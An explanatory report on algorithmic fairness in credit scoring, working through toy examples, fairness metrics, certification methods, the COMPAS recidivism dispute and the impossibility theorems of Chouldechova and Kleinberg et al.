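# Fairness guarantees for automated loan decisions, and what the COMPAS dispute showed

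## How does a lender's model decide, and what could a fairness guarantee promise?

Credit scoring means estimating how likely a person is to fall behind on a loan, based on what the lender knows about them. Statistical models have done this since about the 1940s, according to *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States. Lenders now use them to approve, refuse and price loans. Because the models learn from past loans, they can carry past discrimination into new decisions. Researchers who study fairness in lending try to define that harm precisely and measure it, and some try to prove that a given decision is free of it.

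Research on algorithmic fairness grew fast after 2016, when a dispute began over COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. Definitions of fairness fall into two families. Group fairness requires some statistic, such as the approval rate or an error rate, to be equal across groups. The groups are usually defined by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex that the law or the fairness definition forbids a decision to depend on. Individual fairness requires similar decisions for people who are similar for the purpose at hand.

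### From application form to decision

When a woman asks a bank for a one-year loan, the bank first builds a file on her. The file usually contains her signed application, verification of her identity, and evidence of her financial capacity, which may include a credit bureau report or score. This list comes from *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2007), a chapter of the credit card lending manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another US bank supervisor.

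The lender then turns the file into numbers. A companion chapter from the same year, *Scoring and Modeling*, describes two scores that banks often combine. An application score adds up points for answers on the form, such as income, years in the current job, and whether the applicant rents or owns her home. A bureau score summarises her record with other lenders. The best-known American bureau score, FICO, ranks people by how likely they are to become seriously delinquent in the next 24 months. Errors can enter at this stage even when the model works as intended. The FDIC gives the example of a bank that does not report its customers' credit limits to the bureau. The scoring formula may then use a customer's highest past balance in place of the missing limit, so she appears to be using more of her available credit than she is, and her score can drop.

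A statistical model turns these inputs into a probability of default. Logistic regression remains the standard tool, according to Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *findr*, a study of credit models that trade off accuracy, fairness and ease of explanation. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant to get a number η, and converts η into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−η))

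If η is −2 for this applicant, p is about 0.12, a 12% chance of default. A neural network also outputs a probability, but it replaces the weighted sum with a more flexible function. That function can fit patterns that the sum misses, but it is harder to explain.

The weights come from past loans whose outcome the lender knows. Atif and Giudici (2026) point out in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* that lenders typically have no repayment record for the people they refused, so they fit the model on accepted applicants and then apply it to all applicants.

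The bank makes its decision by comparing the probability with a cut-off. The woman gets her loan if the cut-off is 15% but not if it is 10%. The FDIC says banks set the cut-off based on how much risk they are willing to take, and Medina-Olivares and colleagues add that it may vary with the product, the portfolio and the state of the economy.

The bank can also use the probability of default, p, to set the interest rate. Suppose the bank loses the whole loan when a borrower defaults, and pays 4% a year for the money it lends. It breaks even at the interest rate r for which (1 − p)(1 + r) = 1.04. That rate is about 18% if the chance of default is 12%, and about 9.5% if the chance is 5%. Real lenders recover part of what they lose, so their break-even rates are lower. Still, a model that overstates a borrower's risk can cost her money even when the bank approves her loan, and a fairness measure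 that counts only approvals and refusals won't include that harm.

People still influence these decisions. Managers choose the cut-offs. Where a bank uses two scores, an applicant can pass one and fail the other, and the FDIC says management should use past losses to decide which combinations to approve. Staff can also override a score, and the FDIC expects banks to track how those loans turn out. BankersOnline, a trade publication, once raised the concern that overrides could be unfair, because a loan officer who feels he knows a 37-year-old white man may reverse the system's refusal but may not do the same for a 64-year-old Hispanic woman with the same score.

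It is harder to say how often a person intervenes. Upstart, whose models serve more than 100 US banks and credit unions, says more than 90% of its loans are fully automated, and PYMNTS, a payments news site, reported 91% for the third quarter of 2025. Both figures count only loans made, so they don't measure how many refusals a person reviewed. "Fully automated" also means only that Upstart itself did not intervene.

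### A toy scorecard

Real scorecards are too large to check by hand. Three inputs are enough to follow most of the arguments about fairness:

score = 0.6 × income − 0.8 × debt + 0.3 × A

Income and debt are in standardised units, so that 0 is the average applicant and 1 is one standard deviation above average. A is 1 for a member of the majority group and 0 for a member of the minority. The lender approves at a score of 0.25 or above. (A high score means low risk here, the reverse of a probability of default.)

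A real lender may not use A. According to Atif and Giudici, the protected attribute is usually left out of the model and used only to check the results afterwards. The toy formula includes A so that any dependence on it is easy to see. A real model could depend on A less visibly, through a proxy, a permitted input such as postcode that carries information about the group.

An applicant with income 1 and debt 0.5 gets 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 from those two inputs. If she belongs to the majority, her score rises to 0.5 and she gets the loan; if she belongs to the minority, it stays at 0.2 and she is refused. With the same debt and an income of 1.5, an applicant scores 0.8 in the majority or 0.5 in the minority, and the lender approves the loan either way. With the same debt and an average income, the scores are −0.1 and −0.4, and the lender refuses either way. In general, the decision depends on group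 membership, A, exactly when 0.6 × income − 0.8 × debt is at least −0.05 and below 0.25. Outside that band, the scorecard still gives majority applicants a higher score, but this doesn't change the decision.

### Right and wrong predictions

To judge a model, a lender can run it on old loans and compare its ratings with whether the borrowers repaid. In this report, "positive" means a predicted default, a usage that comes from medicine, where a positive test is also bad news. A false positive is therefore a reliable borrower whom the model rates a bad risk. Authors differ on which outcome to call positive, sometimes within one paper. Atif and Giudici, for example, code a denial as 1 in their mortgage data and an acceptance as 1 in their simulation.

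Here are 100 invented loans, all of which the lender granted, with the ratings a new model would have given them.

| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated a bad risk (positive) | 15 true positives | 10 false positives | 25 |
| Rated a good risk (negative) | 5 false negatives | 70 true negatives | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The base rate, the share of borrowers who defaulted, is 20 in 100. The false positive rate is the share of borrowers who repaid but were rated a bad risk, which is 10 of 80, or 12.5%. The false negative rate is the share of borrowers who defaulted but were rated a good risk, which is 5 of 20, or 25%. The positive predictive value is the share of borrowers rated a bad risk who defaulted, which is 15 of 25, or 60%.

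The 10 false positives thus affect two different rates. A borrower who would have repaid will care about the 12.5%, her chance of being wrongly refused. A loan officer reviewing the refusals will care more about the 60%, the share of them that were correct. Much of the argument over group fairness arises because people in these different positions care about different rates.

A lender that sets a stricter cut-off refuses more people who would have defaulted, but also more who would have repaid. The best cut-off depends on the cost of each mistake. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), a widely used public dataset of bank loans, assigns a cost of 5 to approving a bad risk and 1 to refusing a good one. If p is the chance of default, refusal has the lower expected cost when 5p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p exceeds one in six. The invented model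 above approves 5 bad risks and refuses 10 good ones, so its total cost would be 5 × 5 + 10 × 1 = 35, compared with 100 for approving everyone and 80 for refusing everyone. These figures count only the bank's costs, not the loss to applicants who are wrongly refused.

Fairness experiments often use that German file and a later one from Taiwan. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, reviewed 558 articles from 2014 to mid-2021 and found the German file in 35 and the Taiwanese file in 11. *findr* still used both in 2026.

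German Credit holds 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany granted between 1973 and 1975. Of these, 700 are good and 300 are bad, but bad loans were heavily oversampled, so 30% is not the bank's real default rate. *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, warns that nobody can recover a borrower's sex from the data because single men and non-single women share a code. Yet Fabris and colleagues found researchers still using sex as the protected attribute years after the correction.

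The Taiwan data, which the archive lists as *Default of Credit Card Clients* (2016), cover 30,000 card holders with payment records from April to September 2005. About 22% of them defaulted the following month. The 23 features include sex, age, education and marital status. But *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) leaves protected attributes out of its analysis of these data because the demographic columns are coarse and specific to Taiwan.

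Both files describe people who already had credit. Neither can show what would have become of those whom the lender turned away.

### Four meanings of "guarantee"

Lenders and researchers can use "fairness guarantee" to mean anything from a number in last year's accounts to a theorem about one person's loan.

The most modest guarantee is a statistic measured on past cases. The lender splits its old loans by group, fills in the table above for each, and reports that the false positive rates were, say, 12% and 13%. A regulator can use this to review a whole portfolio, and a lender can use it to check its own model for drift. The result holds only for those loans and that cut-off. Atif and Giudici stress that changing the cut-off may make a model look more or less fair, even though its scores stay the same. An applicant can learn from the statistic how people in her group fared on average, but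 nothing about her own file.

A statistical bound also covers cases that have not happened yet. The simplest tool is Hoeffding's inequality. If a lender measures the approval rate of n applicants drawn at random, the chance that it differs from the true rate by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). With 1,000 applicants and a margin of five percentage points, that chance is below 1.4%. If the lender does this for two groups, with 1,000 applicants from each, the measured gap between their approval rates is within ten points of the true gap with a probability above 97%. Ten points is a wide margin for a fairness claim, and halving it takes four times as many applicants.

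The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes a tool called VeriFair that applies more refined inequalities of this sort to samples from a model of the population. A lender deciding whether to launch a product, or a regulator, could rely on the resulting bound as long as future applicants resemble the sampled ones. A recession or a new advertising campaign can break that assumption. Even a tight bound on the gap between two groups does not rule out that a particular person's decision depended on her race.

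The remaining two meanings are proofs rather than tests. Vidal and Ferry distinguish auditing, which searches for a case that violates the fairness condition, from verification, which proves that no such case exists within a stated range. An audit that finds no violation may have missed one. A proof that a stated fairness condition holds is usually called a certificate.

A global certificate covers the whole model. Some certify a group condition, such as that the minority's approval rate is at least 80% of the majority's. FairSquare, another tool in Vidal and Ferry's survey, checks such conditions by filling regions of possible applicants with boxes whose probability it can compute. This gives lower and upper bounds on each group's approval rate, which tighten as it adds boxes and may become tight enough to show whether the condition holds. The result is exact only for the population it assumes,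 so it may not hold for the lender's actual applicants if the assumed incomes are wrong.

Other global certificates make a claim about every possible applicant, so they don't depend on a particular population. One such claim is that changing A never changes the decision. The toy scorecard fails this test, as the applicant with income 1 and debt 0.5 shows. Deleting the term 0.3 × A makes the claim true, though income and debt may still differ between the groups for unfair reasons. A regulator could ask for a proof of the claim before a model goes live. Applicants could also rely on the proof because it covers all of them, provided the bank runs the model that the proof describes.

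A local certificate covers one applicant, and it can exist even when a global one does not. The scorecard as a whole fails the test, but the person with income 1.5 and debt 0.5 gets the loan whatever the value of A, so the lender can prove that this decision did not depend on group membership. The certificate is reliable only if the proving method is sound, meaning it never certifies a decision that breaks the condition. A sound method may still fail to certify some decisions that meet the condition. Vidal and Ferry call a method complete if, given enough time, it always ends in either a proof or a counterexample.

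This is the version that addresses a refused applicant's own case, and a lender could also use it to answer her complaint. But the toy scorecard refuses a person with average income and debt 0.5 whichever group she belongs to. Her certificate would be valid and would show that A did not decide her case, but it would not show whether 0.8 was a fair weight to put on her debt.

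## What did the COMPAS dispute find?

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) predicts whether a person will commit a new offence, much as a loan scorecard predicts whether a borrower will default. Northpointe, an American company now called equivant, developed it in 1998 and added the prediction of reoffending in 2000. By early 2018 it had scored more than a million people, according to the Dartmouth news release *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

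The software starts from a 137-item questionnaire. Defendants answer some of the items and the rest come from criminal records, according to *Machine Bias*, the May 2016 ProPublica story that began the dispute. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, an article on risk assessment tools, reports that the questions include whether a defendant's parents ever went to jail or prison and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. None of the questions is about race.

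COMPAS gives each defendant a set of scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of any new offence and one for the risk of a violent offence. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Each score is a rank rather than a probability, so a 10 means the defendant is in the riskiest tenth of a comparison population.

Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment, according to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Courts then used it for other purposes. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Wisconsin's corrections department adopted COMPAS statewide in 2012, and judges there began to see the scores in the reports they read before sentencing.

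### ProPublica's count

ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, found almost no American research on whether such scores were racially biased, so its reporters ran their own test, described in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They used Florida's strong open-records laws to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them, by name and date of birth, with county criminal records up to 1 April 2016. They checked 400 of these matches and found that just under 4% were wrong.

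The reporters counted people as reoffenders if police arrested them for a new offence within two years of the score. They left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. They then dropped people with less than two years of follow-up, which left 7,214 people. They counted both "medium" and "high" scores as higher risk, because Northpointe's guide says that supervision agencies take more interest in people with those scores than in those with low ones.

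| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, rated low | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, rated higher risk (false positives) | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, rated low (false negatives) | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

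Of the 1,795 Black defendants who had no new arrest, 805 (about 45%) had a medium or high score, nearly twice the rate for white defendants. The opposite mistake was more common for white defendants. Nearly half of those who did have a new arrest had a low score, compared with 28% of the Black defendants who did. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people.

The last row of the table, by contrast, shows that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for Black and white defendants. Among people rated higher risk, 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants were arrested again. ProPublica published these figures too, but they got much less attention than the error rates.

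The score for violent crime did worse. Only 20% of the people it marked as higher risk were arrested for a violent offence within two years. Its false positive rate was 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white ones.

ProPublica also found a gap between men and women. Among people rated high risk for any new offence, an estimated 61% of the men but 48% of the women reoffended within two years. A judge who assumed that a high rating meant the same for a woman as for a man would have overestimated her risk. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

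### The replies

Northpointe rejected the charge of racial bias. Its researchers Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan published a rebuttal, *COMPAS Risk Scales*, later in 2016. ProPublica had grouped defendants by what they went on to do, whereas Northpointe's researchers grouped them by rating and measured how often the rating turned out wrong. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) explains the difference. On ProPublica's own counts, among defendants rated higher risk, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest. Among those rated low risk, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants did have a new arrest. Neither comparison suggests that the ratings exaggerated the risk of Black defendants, and if anything, a low rating understated it.

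Northpointe's standard, called predictive parity, requires the positive predictive value to be equal across groups. A judge, like the loan officer in the earlier example, sees only the rating and needs it to mean the same thing for every defendant. But a Black defendant who would not have reoffended can object that he had a 45% chance of a wrong rating, compared with 23% for a white defendant who would not have reoffended. Northpointe also complained that ProPublica had not reported overall accuracy by race, which was similar, with correct ratings for 64% of Black defendants and 67% of white defendants.

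The criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp argued in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, in September 2016, that ProPublica had tested COMPAS on the wrong people. Northpointe had built the reoffending scores for people on probation or parole, but ProPublica included only defendants awaiting trial in its analysis. This is a fair point about the tool, but it is at least as much a criticism of Broward County, which was using those scores for defendants awaiting trial.

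They also objected that ProPublica had merged three risk bands into two. They said the usual practice is to run the test twice, counting the medium band first as high and then as low, and they did so on a slightly smaller sample. With medium counted as low, the false positive rates fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white ones. Fewer people are wrongly classed as high risk under that rule, but the inequality remains, and the ratio between the groups grows from about two to nearly three. ProPublica had already reported a similar result, 16% against 5%.

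Another of their criticisms is stronger. ProPublica claimed that a high score separated reoffenders from others less sharply among Black defendants, based on a result with a p-value of 0.0574. That just misses the conventional threshold of 0.05, and researchers would normally use a much stricter threshold for a sample of more than 10,000 people.

Flores and colleagues mainly argued that a higher average score for one group is not evidence of bias if that group really does have more new arrests. They tested for calibration within groups, which means that a given score should go with the same average outcome in every group. They took this test from the professional standards for educational and psychological testing. In their sample of 5,278 Black and white defendants, the share with a new arrest was as follows:

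| COMPAS rating | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |
| All | 52% | 39% |

The rates within each band are much closer than the overall rates of 52% and 39%. The score also ranked people about equally well in both groups. A randomly chosen person with a new arrest had a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one about 70% of the time among Black defendants and 69% among white defendants. Flores and colleagues found no evidence of racial bias.

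"No evidence" is a little strong. The six-point gap in the low band is not trivial, and for violent offences the gap in the high band was nine points, 47% against 38%. The finding that race added nothing significant comes from a regression that also held age and sex fixed, whereas calibration holds only the score fixed. Still, the gaps run opposite to ProPublica's complaint, since Black defendants had more arrests than white defendants with the same rating.

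Flores and colleagues also believed that statistical scores predict better than unaided judges and could help reduce imprisonment, and they feared that one widely read story would discourage legislators from supporting them. They didn't endorse COMPAS or the use of any such score at sentencing. They acknowledged that their article had not gone through blind review.

By the end of 2016, the two camps agreed on most of the numbers but disagreed about which ones a fair score has to equalise across groups. In general, no score can equalise them all when the groups have different base rates.

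### An error in the shared data

ProPublica put its data online, and the file became perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness. For three years, nobody seems to have publicly noted a problem with it. Barenstein, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission who did this work outside his job, found the problem by plotting the dates when people received their scores.

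The criminal records ended at the start of April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could be followed for a full two years. ProPublica correctly dropped these people if they had no new arrest, but kept them if they were arrested within two years. As a result, its file included 998 reoffenders who should have been excluded, and everyone in it who was scored after the cut-off was a reoffender.

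When Barenstein removed them, the share of people with a new arrest fell from 45.1% to 36.2%. Removing them changed some of the contested measures more than others.

| | Black, as published | Black, corrected | White, as published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
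| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

The error could not change the false positive rates, because they are calculated only from people without a new arrest, whom it did not affect. The false negative rates barely changed, because the 998 extra reoffenders had about the same mix of scores as the other reoffenders. ProPublica's central finding therefore holds despite the error.

The correction does more damage to the figures Northpointe relied on. Both positive predictive values drop, and the gap between them grows from four percentage points to six. In the corrected data, slightly more than half of white defendants with a medium or high score had no new arrest. Northpointe and Flores et al. both reanalysed ProPublica's files without noticing the error, so the arrest rates they published are also too high.

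Barenstein thought the practical importance might be limited, since nobody built COMPAS from this file. The error matters more for later research, which often uses the file uncorrected. A new model trained on the file will learn an inflated rate of reoffending, whatever fairness property the researchers prove about the model.

### Age, secrecy and a rival with two inputs

ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, even after allowing for prior crimes, later arrests, age and sex. That would suggest that COMPAS was picking up race in some other way. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, disputed this by trying to work out part of the secret formula.

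Northpointe's documentation describes the raw score as a weighted sum that adds points for things such as criminal history and subtracts points for the defendant's current age and age at first arrest. If that were exactly right, the lowest scores at each age should lie on a straight line, because they would belong to people with no record and nothing else to add points. Rudin and colleagues plotted the Broward scores and found that this line bends. In the curve they fitted, each extra year of age lowers the raw score by 0.056 up to about age 33, by 0.032 from there to about 50, and by 0.021 after that.

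The shape of this curve matters for the argument about race because, if Black and white defendants differ in age, an analyst who adjusts for age incorrectly may attribute an effect of age to race. After subtracting their estimate of the age effect, Rudin and colleagues found that the score did not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history. Their reconstruction rests on assumptions that only Northpointe could verify. They had no data on the questions about work, education and drug use, and Northpointe objected that they had read its published equation too literally. The safest conclusion is that ProPublica's 45% figure is unreliable and that nobody outside the company can say what the right figure is.

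Rudin and colleagues also built a model that used only age, and by ProPublica's standard it was as unfair as COMPAS. A rule based only on age can produce unequal false positive rates only if the racial groups differ in age. So the inequality ProPublica measured can be explained without any hidden use of race. That may clear the formula's designers of intent to discriminate, but it doesn't correct the score of a 22-year-old who was wrongly rated high risk.

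Rudin and colleagues were more worried about error. They found many people in Broward County with long criminal records and low scores. Because the formula is secret, they couldn't tell whether someone had mistyped an entry, the software had miscalculated, or the answers to the unseen questions justified the low scores. They point to documented cases in which wrong criminal records led to wrong COMPAS scores and the person had no way to correct the decision afterwards. *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a commentary on their paper, mentions one such case, in which a parole board turned down a Mr Rodríguez on the basis of an error.

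A company can defend secrecy if it pays for better predictions. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, cast doubt on that. They recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real Broward defendants, giving sex, age, current charge, and numbers of adult and juvenile offences. The volunteers guessed whether each defendant would reoffend within two years, and learned after every guess whether they were right. They averaged 62%, against 65% for COMPAS. A simple formula with only two inputs, age and number of prior convictions, did about as well as COMPAS. It also reproduced almost the same racial disparities, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*

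Equivant replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items measure an offender's needs and play no part in the risk score, and that Dressel and Farid had not tested their own model on an independent sample. The first point is a useful correction, but if the risk score uses few inputs, it is less surprising that a formula with two could match its accuracy.

The comparison with lay people held up less well. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment on the same kind of data and got nearly the same result, 64% for people and 65% for COMPAS. But when they asked about violent offences, which only 11% of the defendants went on to commit, COMPAS scored 89%, while people scored 83% if they learned the answer after each guess and 60% if they did not. A rule that predicts no violence from anyone would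 also score 89%, so the gap reflects people's errors more than COMPAS's skill. On two datasets from another risk tool, that tool also beat the volunteers. Judges rarely get immediate feedback, so Dressel and Farid's volunteers probably had an easier task than a court does. None of this affects the finding about the two-input formula, which is the one that bears on secrecy.

### An arrest is not a crime

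All of these studies judge whether a prediction was right by new arrests. Police don't catch everyone who offends, and they arrest some people who have done nothing. If they watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, arrest records will differ between groups even if their members behave the same way.

In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 people each include 400 who commit a new offence. Police arrest 300 of the 400 in the first group and 200 in the second, so the recorded reoffending rates are 30% and 20%. A score trained on these records will rate the first group as riskier, and it can pass a calibration test perfectly because the test uses the same records. This is label bias, and more data of the same kind would not reveal it.

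ProPublica's measure has the same weakness. The 200 uncaught offenders in the second group are counted as people who did not reoffend, so any of them with a high score counts as a false positive. The Broward County data can't show whether white offenders escaped arrest more often than Black offenders. If they did, the true false positive rate for white defendants would probably be below 23%, and the racial gap would be wider than ProPublica reported.

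The participants knew that arrests might not measure reoffending fairly. ProPublica quoted Canadian researchers who, writing about a different risk score, suggested that bias within the justice system might distort the measurement of "true" recidivism. Flores and colleagues listed the reliance on arrests as a limit of their study, and wrote that the different arrest rates reflect both defendants' behaviour and the criminal justice system. But their conclusion that higher scores for Black defendants mostly reflect "true differences in the likelihood of recidivism" depends on arrests being a fair measure of conduct, which they did not show.

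### Eric Loomis and the secret score

While this argument was beginning, Eric Loomis was challenging his own COMPAS score in Wisconsin. Prosecutors in La Crosse County said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and said he had driven the car only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included a COMPAS assessment, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales.

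The same report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor still urged the judge to use them. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision, and the risk assessment, which together suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". He imposed two consecutive sentences totaling six years in prison and five years under supervision.

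Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing on three grounds. He argued that he could not check the accuracy of a score whose formula was a trade secret, that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence, and that COMPAS improperly took his sex into account. His expert witness testified that a court using COMPAS does not know which state's population it is comparing the defendant with.

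The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in July 2016. He had received the same report as the judge, with a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, such as 12 previous arrests. He could check and dispute the answers, and he could argue that other facts made the score wrong. The formula was secret, so he couldn't see how much each answer counted. The court thought that his chance to challenge the answers and the score was enough for due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure.

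It did, however, restrict what judges may do. They may consider a COMPAS score, but it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. Nor may they use it to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. Any report that contains a score must warn the judge of four things:

- The company keeps the weights and the method of calculation secret.
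- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- Its users must keep checking and adjusting it as populations change.

ProPublica's analysis, then seven weeks old, was among the studies that the court cited, along with Northpointe's disagreement.

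These limits are hard to enforce. The trial judge said afterwards that he had used the score only to confirm what he already thought, and would have passed the same sentence without it. A defendant has almost no way to prove otherwise. The warnings also concern groups and populations, so a judge who reads all four still doesn't know whether the score in front of her is wrong. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

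### From defendants to borrowers

Rudin and colleagues name lending and credit scoring among the fields where secret algorithms make important decisions. A refused borrower is in much the same position as Loomis. She can correct a mistake in her credit file, but she usually can't see how much weight the lender's model gave each entry, so she can't tell whether the mistake mattered. She also may not know that something is missing from the file, such as the unreported credit limits in the FDIC's example.

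Unequal errors also carry over to lending, because they come from applying a cut-off to groups with different records, which lenders routinely do. A lender could show that applicants rated as bad risks default equally often in every group, and still wrongly refuse reliable borrowers in one group twice as often as in another.

A missed payment is a more direct record of conduct than an arrest, because arrests also depend on policing. But the lender's own choices can affect who misses a payment and who is recorded as a defaulter. A higher interest rate makes a borrower's instalments larger, and a borrower whose bank agrees to postpone a payment may never appear as a defaulter. If a lender has treated groups differently in these ways, the default labels used to train its next model will reflect the difference.

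Other parts of the dispute do not apply to lending. Loomis stood to lose his liberty, and he could invoke a constitutional right against the state. An applicant refused by a private bank has to rely on lending and consumer law instead, but she can also try another bank. Unlike a court, a lender loses profit when it turns away a reliable borrower, so it has some reason to look for its false positives. That reason is weaker when a default costs several times as much as a lost customer.

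A lender's false positives are also much harder to count. ProPublica could count those of COMPAS in Broward County because many defendants with high scores were released, and public records showed whether police arrested them again. A bank has no such record for the applicants it refuses.

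## Why can a risk score not satisfy every group measure of fairness?

ProPublica and Northpointe reached opposite verdicts on COMPAS because they compared different rates, and a lender's model can produce the same conflict. Suppose a lender scores two groups of 1,000 borrowers each, and 10% of Group 1 and 20% of Group 2 later default. In this invented example, the lender knows how every loan turned out.

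| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulted, rated a bad risk | 60 | 120 |
| Defaulted, rated a good risk | 40 | 80 |
| Repaid, rated a bad risk | 60 | 120 |
| Repaid, rated a good risk | 840 | 680 |
| Approval rate | 88% | 76% |
| False positive rate | 6.7% | 15% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 50% |

In both groups, half of the borrowers rated as bad risks default, and the model misses 40% of defaulters. But it rates 15% of reliable borrowers in Group 2 as bad risks, compared with 6.7% in Group 1.

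### The main measures

Equal approval rates, also known as demographic parity or statistical parity, require the lender to approve the same share of each group. Anyone can check this without knowing who repaid. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections. A lender could meet the requirement by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. And a model that predicted every default correctly would fail the requirement, because it would approve 90% of Group 1 and 80% of Group 2.

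Error rates are equal when the false positive rate and the false negative rate each match across groups, a condition Hardt and colleagues call equalised odds. They also propose a weaker version, equal opportunity, under which people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group. Here "positive" means a predicted default, so equal opportunity means equal false positive rates. Hardt and colleagues treat repayment as the positive outcome, so they describe the same rule as equal true positive rates. The lender in the table fails both versions.

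The lender achieves equal predictive value, which is the predictive parity that Northpointe defended. But a good-risk rating is less reliable in Group 2, where 80 of the 760 people who received one defaulted (10.5%), than in Group 1, where 40 of 880 did (4.5%).

A risk score is calibrated within groups if people with the same score default at the same rate whichever group they belong to. Flores and colleagues applied this test to COMPAS. It uses the scores themselves, before the lender sets a cut-off. A stricter form also requires the score to equal the default rate, so that 20% of the people who score 0.2 default. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out that even a calibrated score can have unequal predictive values once there is a cut-off. This is because the people rated bad risks in one group may be further past the cut-off than those in another, and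 so default more often.

### Why equal predictive value leads to unequal errors

Chouldechova showed that three of these quantities and the base rate are tied together by simple arithmetic. Take a group of N borrowers with base rate p, so that pN of them default. (Here p describes the whole group, not one applicant's chance of default.) The model catches a share 1 − FNR of the defaulters, which gives pN(1 − FNR) true positives. For each true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N borrowers who repay gives the false positive rate:

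FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the lending example, the last two factors are 1 and 0.6 in both groups, but the first factor, the odds of default, is 0.111 in Group 1 and 0.25 in Group 2. The false positive rates are therefore 6.7% and 15%.

The lender can equalise the false positive rates, but then another measure must differ between the groups. If it lowers Group 2's rate to 6.7% and keeps the predictive value at 50%, it will miss 73% of that group's defaulters instead of 40%. If it raises Group 1's rate to 15%, it will wrongly refuse 75 more reliable borrowers, and only 31% of that group's bad-risk ratings will be correct.

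The Broward County counts also fit the formula. The base rate was 51.4% for Black defendants and 39.4% for white defendants. For Black defendants, the three factors are 1.059, 0.588 and 0.720, and their product is the false positive rate of about 45% that ProPublica found. Using the white defendants' base rate and leaving the other two factors unchanged lowers the first factor to 0.649 and the product to about 27%, close to the white defendants' actual rate of 23%. Most of the gap between the groups therefore follows from their different base rates. The rest arises mainly because COMPAS missed a larger share of the white defendants who were arrested again.

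This does not show that COMPAS was fair. The base rates are arrest rates, so any bias in who gets arrested carries through the formula into the error rates. Barenstein's correction of the data lowers both base rates but leaves them 13 percentage points apart, so the conflict remains.

The harm from unequal error rates depends on the consequences of a bad rating. Chouldechova calculates this harm for a sentencing rule that raises the penalty from a minimum to a maximum when a person is rated high-risk. Among people who don't reoffend, the two groups' average penalties differ by that increase times the gap in false positive rates. The same calculation works for loan prices. If a bad-risk rating adds 5 percentage points to the interest rate, reliable borrowers pay an average of 0.33 extra points in Group 1 and 0.75 in Group 2.

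### The theorem for scores

The formula concerns ratings with a cut-off, so a lender might hope to avoid the conflict by using the probabilities themselves. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this does not work. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within groups, in the strict form.
- People who repay have the same average score in both groups.
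- People who default have the same average score in both groups.

They call the last two conditions balance, which is the equivalent of equal error rates for a score with no cut-off. They prove that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts every outcome perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

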